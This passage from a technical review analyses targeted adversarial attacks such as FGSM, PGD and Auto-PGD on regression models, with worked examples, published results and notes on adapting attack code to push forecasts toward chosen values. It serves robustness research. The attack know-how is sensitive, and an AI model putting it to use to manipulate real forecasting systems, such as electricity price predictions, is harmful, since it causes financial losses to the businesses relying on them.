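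These numbers don't apply directly to a numeric target, because the attack still has to converge on the target after getting close. To check whether T is large enough, the attacker can double it with α fixed, then double it again with α halved. If the best target error hardly changes either time, more steps of this kind are unlikely to help from that starting point.

A different starting point may still help, because PGD can get stuck where every small step makes the error worse. Attackers usually run PGD from several random points and keep the best result for each input. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) used 50 steps from each of ten random starts in its regression experiments and kept the result with the largest loss. A targeted attacker would keep the one with the smallest target error. Ten starts require ten times as many gradients as one, and they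 don't improve the attack on a linear model.

### Which loss to minimise

For one output, squared and absolute error give PGD identical steps, just as they do for FGSM.

The threshold loss (hinge loss) that Meng and colleagues used also gives the same steps until the prediction passes the threshold. The attack then stops, which can help with exact targets too. With the target at 2.02 and α = 0.025, the attack stops at 2.025 under the hinge loss, whereas under squared error it keeps going back to 2.00. But under the hinge loss the attack never comes back from an overshoot, so for the target at 2.06 it stops at 2.075, although 2.05 was closer.

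If the attacker drops the sign function, the length of each step depends on the size of the gradient. With squared error, the raw gradient shrinks along with the gap, so the steps become shorter as the prediction approaches the target. In the linear example, multiplying the raw gradient by a step size of 0.5 reduces the remaining gap by 38% each time. The gap to 2.06 shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.0055 in five steps, without oscillating. With absolute error, the steps don't shorten this way, because the gradient keeps the same size until the prediction reaches the target.

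Yang and colleagues had to try step sizes from 1 to more than 10,000 when using raw gradients, because their classifiers' gradients were so small. After seven raw-gradient steps, 59% of the pixel changes had reached the edge of the budget, compared with 87% for sign steps, and the attack was slightly weaker. Leaving budget unused is a handicap when the goal is maximum damage or a distant target, but it matters much less for a nearby target, which doesn't need the full budget.

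When a model has several outputs, the choice of loss affects even sign steps, because it determines how much each output contributes to the gradient. Squared error gives the most weight to the outputs furthest from their targets. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) compared losses for attacks on networks that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. Endpoint error, the distance between the predicted and desired motion, worked best, and cosine similarity, which earlier attacks had used, worked worst. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of motion, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted speed matches the target.

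A poor loss can also make extra steps less useful. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) tried to make such a network predict no motion at all, with ε = 8/255 and α = 0.01. Five steps were enough to use the whole budget, yet ordinary PGD left the outline of a moving car largely intact after five steps, and parts of the original prediction remained after 40. When Agnihotri and colleagues gave more weight to pixels still far from the target, five steps substantially changed the car and the background, and 40 brought the prediction very close to zero motion.

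Luszczynski built the target into the loss. The attack was meant to change the slope m of a stock forecast, so that a falling stock might look like a rising one. To push the slope up or down, the attack minimises an exponential loss that keeps falling as the slope moves in the chosen direction. To flatten the forecast, it minimises a multiple of m². The table gives the average slope between the first and last points of the forecast.

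| Aim | Average slope |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0337 |
| Up | 0.0676 |
| Down | −0.0002 |
| Flat | 0.0180 |

The downward attack came closer to an average of zero than the attack that aimed for zero. Luszczynski suggests that the squared penalty was too weak compared with the exponential one. That explanation is hard to reconcile with sign steps, whose size doesn't depend on the strength of the penalty. Both losses produce the same steps for a rising forecast until it is flat, but if the forecast is falling, the squared loss raises the slope while the downward attack lowers it further.

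More likely, the flattening attack pushed rising stocks down and falling stocks up, and these changes partly cancelled in the average. The downward attack's average slope of almost zero could likewise come from many steep slopes in both directions. The slopes' average distance from zero would show which attack flattened the forecasts better, because opposite slopes wouldn't cancel.

### An early test on brain signals

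The 2019 experiments by Meng and colleagues are an early example of repeated steps toward a chosen change in a regression output. They used two sets of brain recordings. The first, from 15 people in a driving experiment with about 1,000 samples each, was used to predict drowsiness. The second, from 17 people who responded to a visual signal in 465 to 843 trials each, was used to predict reaction time. The models were ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large weights, and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Both used the strength of the brain signal in two frequency bands. Meng and colleagues trained models both on the person they later tested and on everyone else.

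Meng and colleagues used an iterated attack with the hinge loss to try to raise each prediction by at least 0.2. The attack took 25 sign steps of 0.001, and they searched over budgets from 0.001 to 0.03. Since 25 steps of 0.001 cover at most 0.025, budgets above that could make no difference.

They compared it with an adaptation of a classifier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the Euclidean size of the input change plus c times the hinge loss. A larger c gives more weight to reaching the threshold and less to keeping the change small. The attack repeats the optimisation nine times to find a good balance, which makes it much slower. The table gives the mean prediction before and after each attack for six of the eight combinations, with the size of the input change in brackets.

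| Task, training data and model | Before | Iterated sign steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, same person, network | 0.3715 | 0.6168 (1.73) | 0.5717 (0.59) |
| Drowsiness, other people, ridge | 0.2499 | 0.4790 (2.69) | 0.4499 (0.87) |
| Drowsiness, other people, network | 0.2371 | 0.4967 (1.34) | 0.4374 (0.40) |
| Reaction time, same person, network | 0.5318 | 0.7515 (7.84) | 0.7319 (3.70) |
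| Reaction time, other people, ridge | 0.5384 | 0.7657 (1.53) | 0.7385 (0.47) |
| Reaction time, other people, network | 0.5333 | 0.7884 (2.31) | 0.7337 (0.53) |

Both attacks passed the threshold on at least about 99% of inputs, while random noise of similar size never did. Changes made for one model also shifted the predictions of the other. In the first row, the iterated attack raised the mean by 0.2453, and the Carlini-Wagner attack raised it by 0.2002 with about a third of the distortion.

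The overshoot can be traced to the step size because the hinge loss has no gradient beyond the threshold. On each input, only the step that crossed the threshold can have caused the overshoot. An average overshoot of 0.045 means that these steps moved the output by at least 0.045 on average. If the overshoots were spread evenly between zero and a full step, a typical step moved the output by about 0.09, and two or three steps would have been enough. In that case, the attack had many more steps than it needed, but each was too large to reach an exact target.

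The Carlini-Wagner attack causes less distortion because it stops almost exactly at the threshold and concentrates the change on the most influential inputs, whereas sign steps change all inputs equally. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much distortion shorter sign steps would have avoided. It is also dated as a test of methods, because the models were small.

### Ten steps against a price forecast

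Kortmann and Cramer's 2026 study shows why the number of steps matters for conclusions about real damage. Their network predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German electricity market. They preferred repeated steps to FGSM partly because FGSM produces spiky changes that are easier to notice. Every attack took ten steps from the original input. The targeted version minimised the summed squared distance to the mirrored prices.

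The untargeted attack changed the forecasts two to three times as much as the attack toward the mirrored target did, but raised production costs less. It tended to move all prices up or down together, which leaves mostly the same hours cheapest. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a user could overlook changes up to ε = 0.1, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Within that limit, all four industrial processes they simulated kept more than 90% of the savings from shifting production to cheap hours.

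Those savings were €896,000 in November 2024 for a plant that produces hydrogen from water. The mirrored attack cost the plant €40,900 at ε = 0.1 and €785,500 at ε = 0.5. An aluminium plant that normally saved €305,000 lost €401,500 at ε = 0.5, so it would have done better to ignore the forecast and produce at a constant rate.

Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge that their method takes steps toward the best attack without solving for it. The 90% figure therefore applies only to this attack, and the factories might keep less of their savings under a stronger one. The mirrored target is far from the original forecast, so imprecise steps are unlikely to be the problem. Ten steps from a single start could still miss better combinations of changes to the wind, solar and load data, especially if the effect of one depends on the others. Repeating the attack with 20 and 40 steps of the same size, and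 from several starts, would show whether the factories still keep 90%.

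## What does Auto-PGD change when the goal is a number rather than a class?

PGD's result depends on a step size the attacker must choose in advance. Auto-PGD starts with very large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so the attacker chooses only the number of iterations.

### The original algorithm

Croce and Hein developed Auto-PGD because poorly tuned attacks kept making weak classifiers look robust. They attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size. The loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and PGD doesn't adjust when this happens.

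Auto-PGD searches the allowed region for the input that maximizes an objective, usually a classifier's loss on the correct label. The first step size is η = 2ε, the full width of the region in every input value, so a step can move a value from one edge to the other. If the attack starts from the original input, at the center of the region, the projection cuts the first step to ε, which gives the same result as FGSM.

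From the second step on, the algorithm adds momentum:

z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇objective)),

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. This damps sudden reversals while the steps are large.

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve η. The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the total number of iterations. The first comes after 22% of the run and the next after a further 19%, and the gaps keep shrinking by three percentage points until they reach 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints are therefore 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

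- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the objective.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best value found has not improved since.

The 75% rule would miss a cycle in which one step worsens the objective and the next three restore it, because exactly 75% of the steps are improvements. The other condition catches this cycle. After halving the step size, the algorithm resumes from the best point found so far.

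On classifiers, Auto-PGD's gain over well-tuned PGD was consistent but small. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that most often did best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still counts Auto-PGD among the best attacks when the budget limits each input value separately.

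### The regression version

Govindarajulu and colleagues adapted the algorithm to forecasting and note that their version works for any regression model. It runs as follows:

1. Take one step from the original input x₀ against the gradient of L(f(x), y'), the loss between the prediction and the target, to get x₁.
2. Compare the losses at x₀ and x₁, and store the point with the smaller loss as the best so far.
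3. In each later iteration, take a step against the loss gradient, project, add momentum and project again.
4. If the new loss is smaller than the best one, store the new point as the best.
5. At a checkpoint, apply the two conditions, counting a step as successful if it lowered the loss. If either condition holds, halve η and return to the best point.

Govindarajulu and colleagues list three changes to Auto-PGD. First, they replace the classifier's objective with the loss to the target y', so every comparison checks for a smaller value instead of a larger one. Second, y' can be any of their shifted or capped forecasts. Third, they initialise the search with one PGD step.

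The original algorithm already includes that initial step. The reversed comparisons don't change the method either, since minimising L is the same as maximising −L. Croce and Hein wrote their algorithm for any objective function, and none of its steps refer to classes, so an attacker can run it unchanged on a regression model with −L as the objective.

Auto-PGD stores the best point it has found and counts x₀ as a candidate, so it already includes the safeguard that an attacker has to add to PGD.

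Both papers write the Auto-PGD update with the plain gradient, but using the gradient's sign instead could change the attack's behaviour considerably. Croce and Hein explain that the attack uses the sign when the budget limits each value separately, while Govindarajulu and colleagues include it only in their FGSM formulas. In the worked example, with a prediction of 2.00 and a target of 2.06, plain-gradient steps with η = 0.2 and no momentum would each close about 15% of the remaining gap and never overshoot, so the algorithm would not need to halve the step. With the sign, the first step overshoots the target and lands on 2.10.

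Govindarajulu and colleagues also don't report the number of iterations or the initial step size, so we can't tell from their results how often the algorithm halved its step.

### Which parts of AutoAttack still apply

Auto-PGD owes much of its reputation to AutoAttack, the set of four attacks in which Croce and Hein included it. On 49 published classifiers, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Only some of its parts make sense for a regression model:

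| Part of AutoAttack | What it needs | On a regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss | A probability for each class | The search works with a loss to y', but cross-entropy has no meaning |
| Auto-PGD with difference-of-logits-ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes | A ranking of class scores | The search works, but neither the loss nor the list of classes has a counterpart |
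| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label | A boundary between classes | It would need a new goal, such as the smallest change that brings the prediction to y' |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | A score to improve | It works with target error as the score |

*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) tested Auto-PGD and Square Attack on a network that estimates distances from a single image. Square Attack caused a mean error of 0.92 metres after 5,000 queries, while attacks that could change each value by up to 0.1 caused errors of more than 10 metres. Square Attack can therefore run on a regression model, but it may be a weak check on a gradient attack.

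Existing code also needs changes. The Auto-PGD implementation in Torchattacks, a Python library, accepts only the two classification losses. It attacks only inputs that the model classifies correctly and, by default, returns only points that the model misclassifies. If a model has one output, the code always takes class 0 as the prediction. With a target of 2.06, it would therefore treat every input as already misclassified and return it unchanged, which could make the model look perfectly robust.

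The attacker therefore has to replace the loss, remove the accuracy checks, and return the point with the smallest loss. The code also clips inputs to between 0 and 1, so this range has to be changed for standardised data, whose negative values would otherwise be set to 0. The search starts from a random point, so the original input is no longer a candidate unless the attacker adds it.

### Step halving on the worked example

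The table shows a 100-iteration run toward the target of 2.06, using sign steps without momentum. As in the PGD example, a step of size η moves the prediction by η until the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget.

| Stage ends at iteration | Step size η | Prediction alternates between | Best so far | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.2 | 2.10 and 1.90 | 2.10 | 0.04 |
| 41 | 0.1 | 2.00 and 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.04 |
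| 57 | 0.05 | 2.05 and 2.10 | 2.05 | 0.01 |
| 70 | 0.025 | 2.075 and 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.0125 | 2.0625 and 2.05 | 2.0625 | 0.0025 |
| 87 | 0.00625 | 2.0563 and 2.0625 | 2.0625 | 0.0025 |
| 93 | 0.003125 | 2.0594 and 2.0625 | 2.0594 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.0015625 | 2.0609 and 2.0594 | 2.0594 | 0.0006 |

Within each stage, the attack oscillates just as fixed-step PGD does. Only about half the steps lower the loss, which is below the 75% threshold, so the algorithm halves the step size at every checkpoint. The attack then oscillates between two points that are closer together around the target.

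The oscillation stops because Auto-PGD halves the step size. On a linear model, the attack would get back to the target within a few smaller steps even without returning to the best point so far. Returning matters more on a curved model, where large steps may have carried the attack into a worse part of the region.

Momentum changes the early steps. In this example, the second step would land on 1.975 instead of 1.90, and the third on 2.0375, which is closer to the target than 2.10.

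### Why it needs enough iterations

Starting with such large steps delays progress when the target is close to the original prediction. If the target is 2.02, the original prediction is off by only 0.02, and a step improves on it only if it moves the prediction by less than 0.04. Without momentum, the algorithm first takes a step that small at iteration 57, after the third halving. Until then, the best point is the unchanged input. In general, an attack on a linear model must halve its step size j times before it makes any progress, where j is the smallest whole number for which 2ʲ is greater than S/d.

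Momentum can improve the result earlier by landing between the two extremes. Here the third step would again reach 2.0375, with an error of 0.0175. But this depends on where the target lies, whereas halving the step size works for any target that isn't extremely close.

With ten iterations, the checkpoints fall at 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Most decisions then depend on whether a single step succeeded, and few steps remain after the later halvings. Torchattacks uses ten iterations by default, while Croce and Hein used 100 in AutoAttack.

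Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the planned number of iterations, so stopping a long run early is different from planning a short one. Croce and Hein found that runs with more iterations improved more slowly at first but ended at better values. An attacker testing whether 100 iterations are enough should therefore start a new run with 200.

More iterations can't increase precision indefinitely, however, because the schedule never has more than eight checkpoints. On a linear model, the best point after j halvings misses a reachable target by at most S/2ʲ. In a run of 100 iterations, the halving at iteration 99 comes too late to be used, which leaves seven halvings and a maximum error of S/128. In the load forecasting example, where S is 24 megawatts, that is about 0.19 megawatts. A run of 1,000 iterations can use all eight halvings, but this only reduces the maximum error to about 0.09 megawatts.

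PGD with 1,000 fixed steps of ε/1000 would guarantee an error of at most 0.012 megawatts on the same model. The extra iterations in Auto-PGD mostly lengthen its stages, which helps it explore a curved model but doesn't help with a linear one. An attacker who needs more precision can start from Auto-PGD's best point and take one shorter step, scaled to the remaining gap.

### When Auto-PGD should do better than PGD

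Auto-PGD most clearly improves on PGD when PGD's step size is badly chosen. With a fixed step of 0.2, PGD would alternate between 2.10 and 1.90 forever, while Auto-PGD reduces the error to 0.0006 from the same start. Auto-PGD also avoids the problem of fixed steps that are too short to use the whole budget, because its first step already reaches the edge of the budget.

On a near-linear model, Auto-PGD has little advantage over PGD with a well-chosen fixed step. If both keep their best point, 64 PGD steps of ε/64 and 100 Auto-PGD iterations guarantee the same maximum error, S/128. Auto-PGD should therefore help most with nearby targets when the attacker doesn't know how strongly the model responds, or when the response varies a lot between inputs. Torchattacks keeps a separate step size for each input, so one input can take large steps while another takes small ones near its target.

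Auto-PGD has a different advantage on curved models. On the earlier two-input model, Auto-PGD without momentum reaches the target of 2.08 in two steps, while PGD needed four. The first step raises both inputs by the full budget, as FGSM does. The gradient at that point shows that the second input should go down, and a step of 2ε takes it to the opposite edge, where the prediction is 2.08. On other curved models, the large early steps may instead carry the attack out of a region where small steps would get stuck.

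When a model is nearly linear and the target is out of reach, Auto-PGD gets no closer than FGSM, which already gets as close as the perturbation budget allows.

Auto-PGD still relies on gradients that point in a useful direction. In Croce and Hein's comparison, PGD beat it mostly on defences that made the gradients misleading, and PGD did best there with a fixed step of 2ε. On such models, keeping the steps large can work better than refining the search around one point.

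### A related design for tabular data

The inputs to a tabular model often have to obey rules. For example, a loan application can't have a negative income, and a total has to equal the sum of its parts. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) adapted Auto-PGD to such data as constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD). CAPGD attacks classifiers, but its search would also work with a numeric target.

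CAPGD keeps Auto-PGD's initial step of 2ε, momentum, checkpoints and both halving conditions. It adds a penalty to the objective that grows as the input moves further from satisfying the rules. After each step, it also repairs any value that the others determine, such as a total, before it compares losses. A regression version should keep that order, because the repair can move the prediction away from the target. CAPGD runs once from the original input and once from a random point. Its printed algorithm halves the step without returning to the best point.

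Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD with ten iterations on five types of neural network and four datasets covering phishing links, loans, network traffic and survival in intensive care. On one network that detects phishing links, CAPGD reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 12.6%, while an earlier constrained version of PGD reduced it only to 92.8%.

Much of that gap may come from the older attack's step sizes. Its first step is ε/10, and in a ten-iteration run each later step is a tenth of the one before. If the steps have their nominal length, they add up to only about a ninth of the budget.

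A fairer test of the adaptive steps is to remove only them from CAPGD. This raised accuracy on the same network from 12.6% to 30.2%. The largest effect was on a network that predicts survival in intensive care, where accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. Adaptive steps therefore made the attack much stronger on some models, even in short runs. But neither version reduced accuracy on the network traffic data, although a slower search without gradients reduced it to zero for one of the five networks.

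### Auto-PGD in recent regression studies

Some recent regression studies use Auto-PGD, though not necessarily with a chosen target. *DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for networks that estimate depth from pairs of images, includes it. The benchmark's instructions describe a setting for targeted attacks, but according to its appendix, the current implementation supports only untargeted ones.

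*A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time-Series Regression Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses NASA's N-CMAPSS dataset to compare gradient-based attacks, such as Auto-PGD, with one based on reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning attack needs only the model's predictions. It stayed effective against models trained with TRADES, a defence that trains on adversarial examples, while the gradient-based attacks did not. If the defence had made the gradients less useful, adjusting the step size would not have solved the problem.

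Fixed step sizes remain common when the target is a number. *FABLE* (2025), a study of targeted attacks on weather forecasts, used FGSM, fixed-step PGD and an attack based on the Adam optimiser for comparison. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* also used fixed-step PGD.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) uses momentum, as Auto-PGD does, but shrinks its steps on a preset schedule regardless of the attack's progress. Removing both features weakened the attack noticeably, though it kept most of its effect on temperature and wind speed. The attack lost more when the researchers replaced their improved approximation of how the model produces its forecasts, which gives a more useful gradient, with a simpler one.

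## Does the distance to the target decide which attack comes closest?

On a nearly linear model with one output, FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD should all miss by the same amount when the target distance d is larger than the one-step reach S. They should differ only when d is smaller than S, because FGSM then overshoots. Since S varies between models, the same d can be near for one model and far for another.

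### Stock prices and household power

Govindarajulu and colleagues tested all three attacks on two forecasting tasks, each with its own LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence step by step). One LSTM predicts Google's next opening share price from five days of prices and trading volumes. The other predicts a household's power use in the next hour from five hours of seven measurements, such as voltage and current. Before any attack, the root mean squared error on the normalised data was 0.040 for the share price and 0.085 for household power.

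The attacks aimed to double the forecast, reduce it to zero, or cap it at 0.9 for the share price and 0.2 for household power. They targeted first the whole series and then only a stretch of 50 time steps. Perturbation budgets (ε) ranged from 0.01 to 1.5, but the detailed statistics cover only ε = 0.1.

These statistics come from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures how much two distributions differ. Govindarajulu and colleagues computed the forecast error in many short windows, before and after each attack. The KS statistic is 0 if the two sets of errors have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

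| Target | Stock: FGSM | Stock: PGD | Stock: Auto-PGD | Household: FGSM | Household: PGD | Household: Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 1.000 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| Zero | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.992 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| Cap | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.436 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| Double, 50 steps | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.208 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Zero, 50 steps | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.196 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
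| Cap, 50 steps | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

On the stock data, FGSM differs from the iterative attacks only when the target is a cap. The normalised price stays at roughly 0.6 or above in the test year, so doubling it or reducing it to zero would take a shift of at least that much. With ε = 0.1, the attacked forecasts stay far from the doubled values. For these two targets, all three attacks presumably change every influential input by the full ε and end at the same point.

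Forecasts rarely exceed 1.0, so moving one to the cap takes a shift of at most about 0.1. S is probably about that large too, because a forecaster that follows the price should predict roughly 0.1 more if all recent prices were 0.1 higher. FGSM should therefore overshoot the cap on most of the forecasts that start above it.

Household power use often drops close to zero, and doubling a forecast that small takes only a small shift. FGSM's full step would overshoot in those hours, which fits its KS value of 1 for the doubling target, compared with about 0.7 for the iterative attacks.

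### What the KS values can't settle

The KS values and the error curves in the study both compare the attacked forecast with the true value, so they don't measure its distance to the target. Suppose the true value and the original forecast are both 0.30, and the attacker wants 0.60. FGSM overshoots to 0.80, PGD reaches 0.60, and a badly tuned attack stops at 0.40. Their errors against the true value are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The badly tuned attack has the smallest error, although it misses the target by 0.20, as much as FGSM does.

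The lower KS values of the iterative attacks on household power could therefore mean that they hit their targets or that they fell short. Their close agreement favours the first explanation, since two attacks with different step-size rules are unlikely to fall short by the same amount. The plotted forecasts confirm this for the caps. The iterative attacks stop at the household cap and FGSM goes past it, as on the stock data. The vertical axis of the household power plot extends to about −0.1, which suggests that FGSM pushed some forecasts below zero when the target was 0.2.

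PGD and Auto-PGD never differ by more than 0.004. All the household values are multiples of 0.004, which suggests a sample of 250 windows, so the largest difference would be a single window. Such a sample would cover only about ten days of a three-year test period. The agreement is also weak evidence that the two attacks are equally precise. If PGD missed a target by 0.01 and Auto-PGD by 0.001, the difference would be hard to detect among forecast errors of around 0.085.

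The KS values for the 50-step stretch are low for a different reason. About four fifths of the windows lie outside the stretch and don't change, so the statistic can't go much above 0.2. FGSM's 0.208 for doubling household power is close to that limit, and its value of 1 for the whole series is the maximum possible there.

As with Auto-PGD, the study gives no step count for PGD and writes its update without the sign function, here with ε as the step size. Such steps would barely move an input that has little influence on the output. But PGD matches FGSM to three decimals on the distant stock targets, so the code probably either used the sign function or ran long enough to push every influential input to its perturbation limit.

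Govindarajulu and colleagues also conclude that targeted attacks are harder to detect statistically than untargeted ones, which have KS values of 0.959 on the stock data and 1 on the household data. This holds for most of the table, but the targeted FGSM attack meant to double household power also has a KS value of 1.

### Is FGSM bad at near targets?

Govindarajulu and colleagues say FGSM fails at the caps because the targets are "near the original input". The target is an output, so the relevant distance is from the original prediction. With that correction, their explanation fits their results, provided "near" means nearer than S. At ε = 0.1, doubling is a distant target for the share price but often a near one for household power.

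The budget also matters, because S grows with it. At the larger budgets, FGSM changed the stock inputs more than the iterative attacks did, even when the target was double the price or zero. The iterative attacks had probably begun to reach those targets without the full budget, while FGSM always uses all of it.

The study recommends PGD and Auto-PGD for targeted attacks in general, which is sensible for an attacker who doesn't know S. But for the distant stock targets at ε = 0.1, FGSM did equally well with one gradient computation.

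### Targets built from the true future

In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did measure the error against the target. They attacked PatchTST, a Transformer model, and DLinear, a linear model, both of which predict the next 96 time steps. Four of the six datasets contain measurements from electricity transformers, taken hourly in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1 and ETTm2. Of the other two, one has the electricity consumption of 321 customers and the other has 21 kinds of weather measurement.

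The budget was ε = 0.25, and the target was y' = y + 0.1|y|, which is 10% above the series y where y is positive. The table lists the mean absolute error to the target, with the most distant targets first.

| Data | PatchTST: no attack | PatchTST: FGSM | PatchTST: PGD | DLinear: no attack | DLinear: FGSM | DLinear: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.403 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
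| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.358 | 0.282 | 0.267 |
| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.345 | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| ETTm2 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.221 | 0.266 | 0.224 | 0.185 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.255 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.151 |

If the target were 10% above the model's own forecast, an initial distance of 0.420 would require forecasts with an average absolute value of 4.2, which is implausibly large for normalised data. The series y must therefore be the true future, and Feng and colleagues call it the "true sequence" when they describe their untargeted attack.

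Most of the initial distance to the target is the model's own forecast error. On ETTh1, PatchTST's forecast before the attack differs from the target by 0.420 on average and from the true values by 0.405. On ETTh2, the two figures are 0.357 and 0.336.

This makes the experiment an odd model of an attack. The attacker would have to know the true future value, and moving toward the target would often improve the forecast. For example, if the true value is 1.0 and the model predicts 0.6, the target is 1.1. An attack that reaches it reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.1.

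On DLinear, PGD's advantage over FGSM mostly grows as the targets get nearer, from 0.006 on ETTh1, where they are furthest away, to 0.059 on the weather data. On PatchTST, the advantage is at most 0.008 on five datasets but 0.071 on the weather data. The electricity data doesn't fit a simple rule based on distance, because its targets are almost as near as the weather targets, but PGD's advantage on PatchTST is only 0.002. The datasets also differ in S, which Feng and colleagues don't report.

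On the weather data, PGD's mean absolute error against PatchTST is 36% lower than FGSM's, but its mean squared error is only 15% lower. On DLinear, the reductions are 28% and 1%. Squared error gives more weight to large misses, so it mostly reflects the distant targets. PGD must therefore gain mostly on outputs where the miss is small, as it would if FGSM were overshooting nearby targets.

### A linear model exposes a weak PGD

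PGD leaves a larger squared error to the target than FGSM does when attacking DLinear on the electricity data. The table gives the mean squared error to the target for both attacks and two others on all six datasets.

| Data (DLinear) | FGSM | PGD | Adapted Carlini-Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.308 | 0.279 | 0.270 | 0.254 |
| ETTm1 | 0.229 | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| ETTh2 | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
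| ETTm2 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Electricity | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Weather | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The adapted Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the input change plus the squared error to the target. Fre-CW adds a loss that compares the frequencies in the attacked input with those in the original, and the frequencies in the forecast with those in the target. Both use the Adam optimiser for up to 100 iterations.

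Feng and colleagues credit the better results to optimising the input directly instead of following gradient signs. This can't be the whole explanation on DLinear. The model is linear, so the squared error is a convex function of the input and has no poor local minima. With enough sufficiently small steps, PGD would do at least as well as any other attack with the same budget, but it does worse than both optimised attacks on all six datasets.

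If all four attacks had the same budget, PGD must therefore have stopped too early or used unsuitable steps. Using absolute error as the loss wouldn't explain the result either, because that loss is also convex and the optimised attacks beat PGD on it too. The paper doesn't give PGD's step count, and its printed formula again uses ε as the step size without the sign function.

FGSM and PGD may not have had equal budgets. The paper defines ε as a limit on the total Euclidean length of the change, but its FGSM formula changes every input value by ε. If PGD was held to the Euclidean limit, which is stricter, it could change the input much less than FGSM could. In either case, the small gaps between the two attacks in most of the PatchTST results are weak evidence that extra steps don't help.

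### Moving the target and nothing else

Comparing datasets mixes the effect of distance with their other differences. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, came much closer to isolating that effect. They attacked Monodepth2, a network that estimates how far away each part of a scene is from a single image. The target was the network's own depth estimate, scaled up or down by a fixed percentage. They raised the percentage from 5% to as much as 45% while keeping the model, the 200 street scenes and the budgets the same.

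The attack ran 500 steps of gradient descent and clipped the change in the input to the budget. The error is the difference between the depth predicted under attack and the target depth, as a percentage of the target depth.

| Budget per colour value | Scaling by 5% | Scaling by 10% | Larger scalings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 1% | about 3% | reaches its limit at about 15% |
| 0.005 | not stated | not stated | reaches its limit at about 20% |
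| 0.01 | not stated | not stated | error below 5% at 30% |
| 0.02 | below 0.5% | below 0.5% | error about 1% at 30%, below 2% at 45% |

With the two smallest budgets, once the target was out of reach, the error rose by about 4 percentage points for every further 5 points of scaling. An attack that could change the depth by only a fixed percentage would show nearly the same rise when moving the scene away. If it can increase the depth by at most 10%, it misses a 20% target by 10% of the original depth, or 8.3% of the target depth. It misses a 25% target by 12% of the target depth, which is 3.7 points more.

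The same calculation gives a rise of about 7 points when the attacker brings the scene closer, so the fit is worse in that direction. Part of the difference comes from the error measure, which divides by a smaller target depth. This may also be why Wong and colleagues found large scalings easier to achieve away from the camera than toward it.

More steps probably wouldn't have extended the limits much, because runs of 800 and 1,000 steps gave only slightly better results. But the transition at the limit is gradual. At the smallest budget, the error already triples between the 5% and 10% targets. A depth map has thousands of outputs, and some probably reach their limits earlier than others.

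Wong and colleagues also tried an attack designed for image segmentation, which labels every pixel. Its loss has one term that pulls the output toward the target and another that pushes it away from the original prediction. Both terms help against a classifier, because lowering the probability of the original label raises the others. When the model predicts depth, the second term keeps pushing after the output has reached the target, so the attack overshoots, and extra steps don't prevent this. It had a higher error than the simpler loss in all their comparisons at 5% and 10%.

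### Stopping motion and reversing it

*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* used two targets for the motion-estimation network RAFT. One was no motion, and the other was the original motion in reverse. Both targets lie in the same direction from the original motion, but the reversed one is exactly twice as far away.

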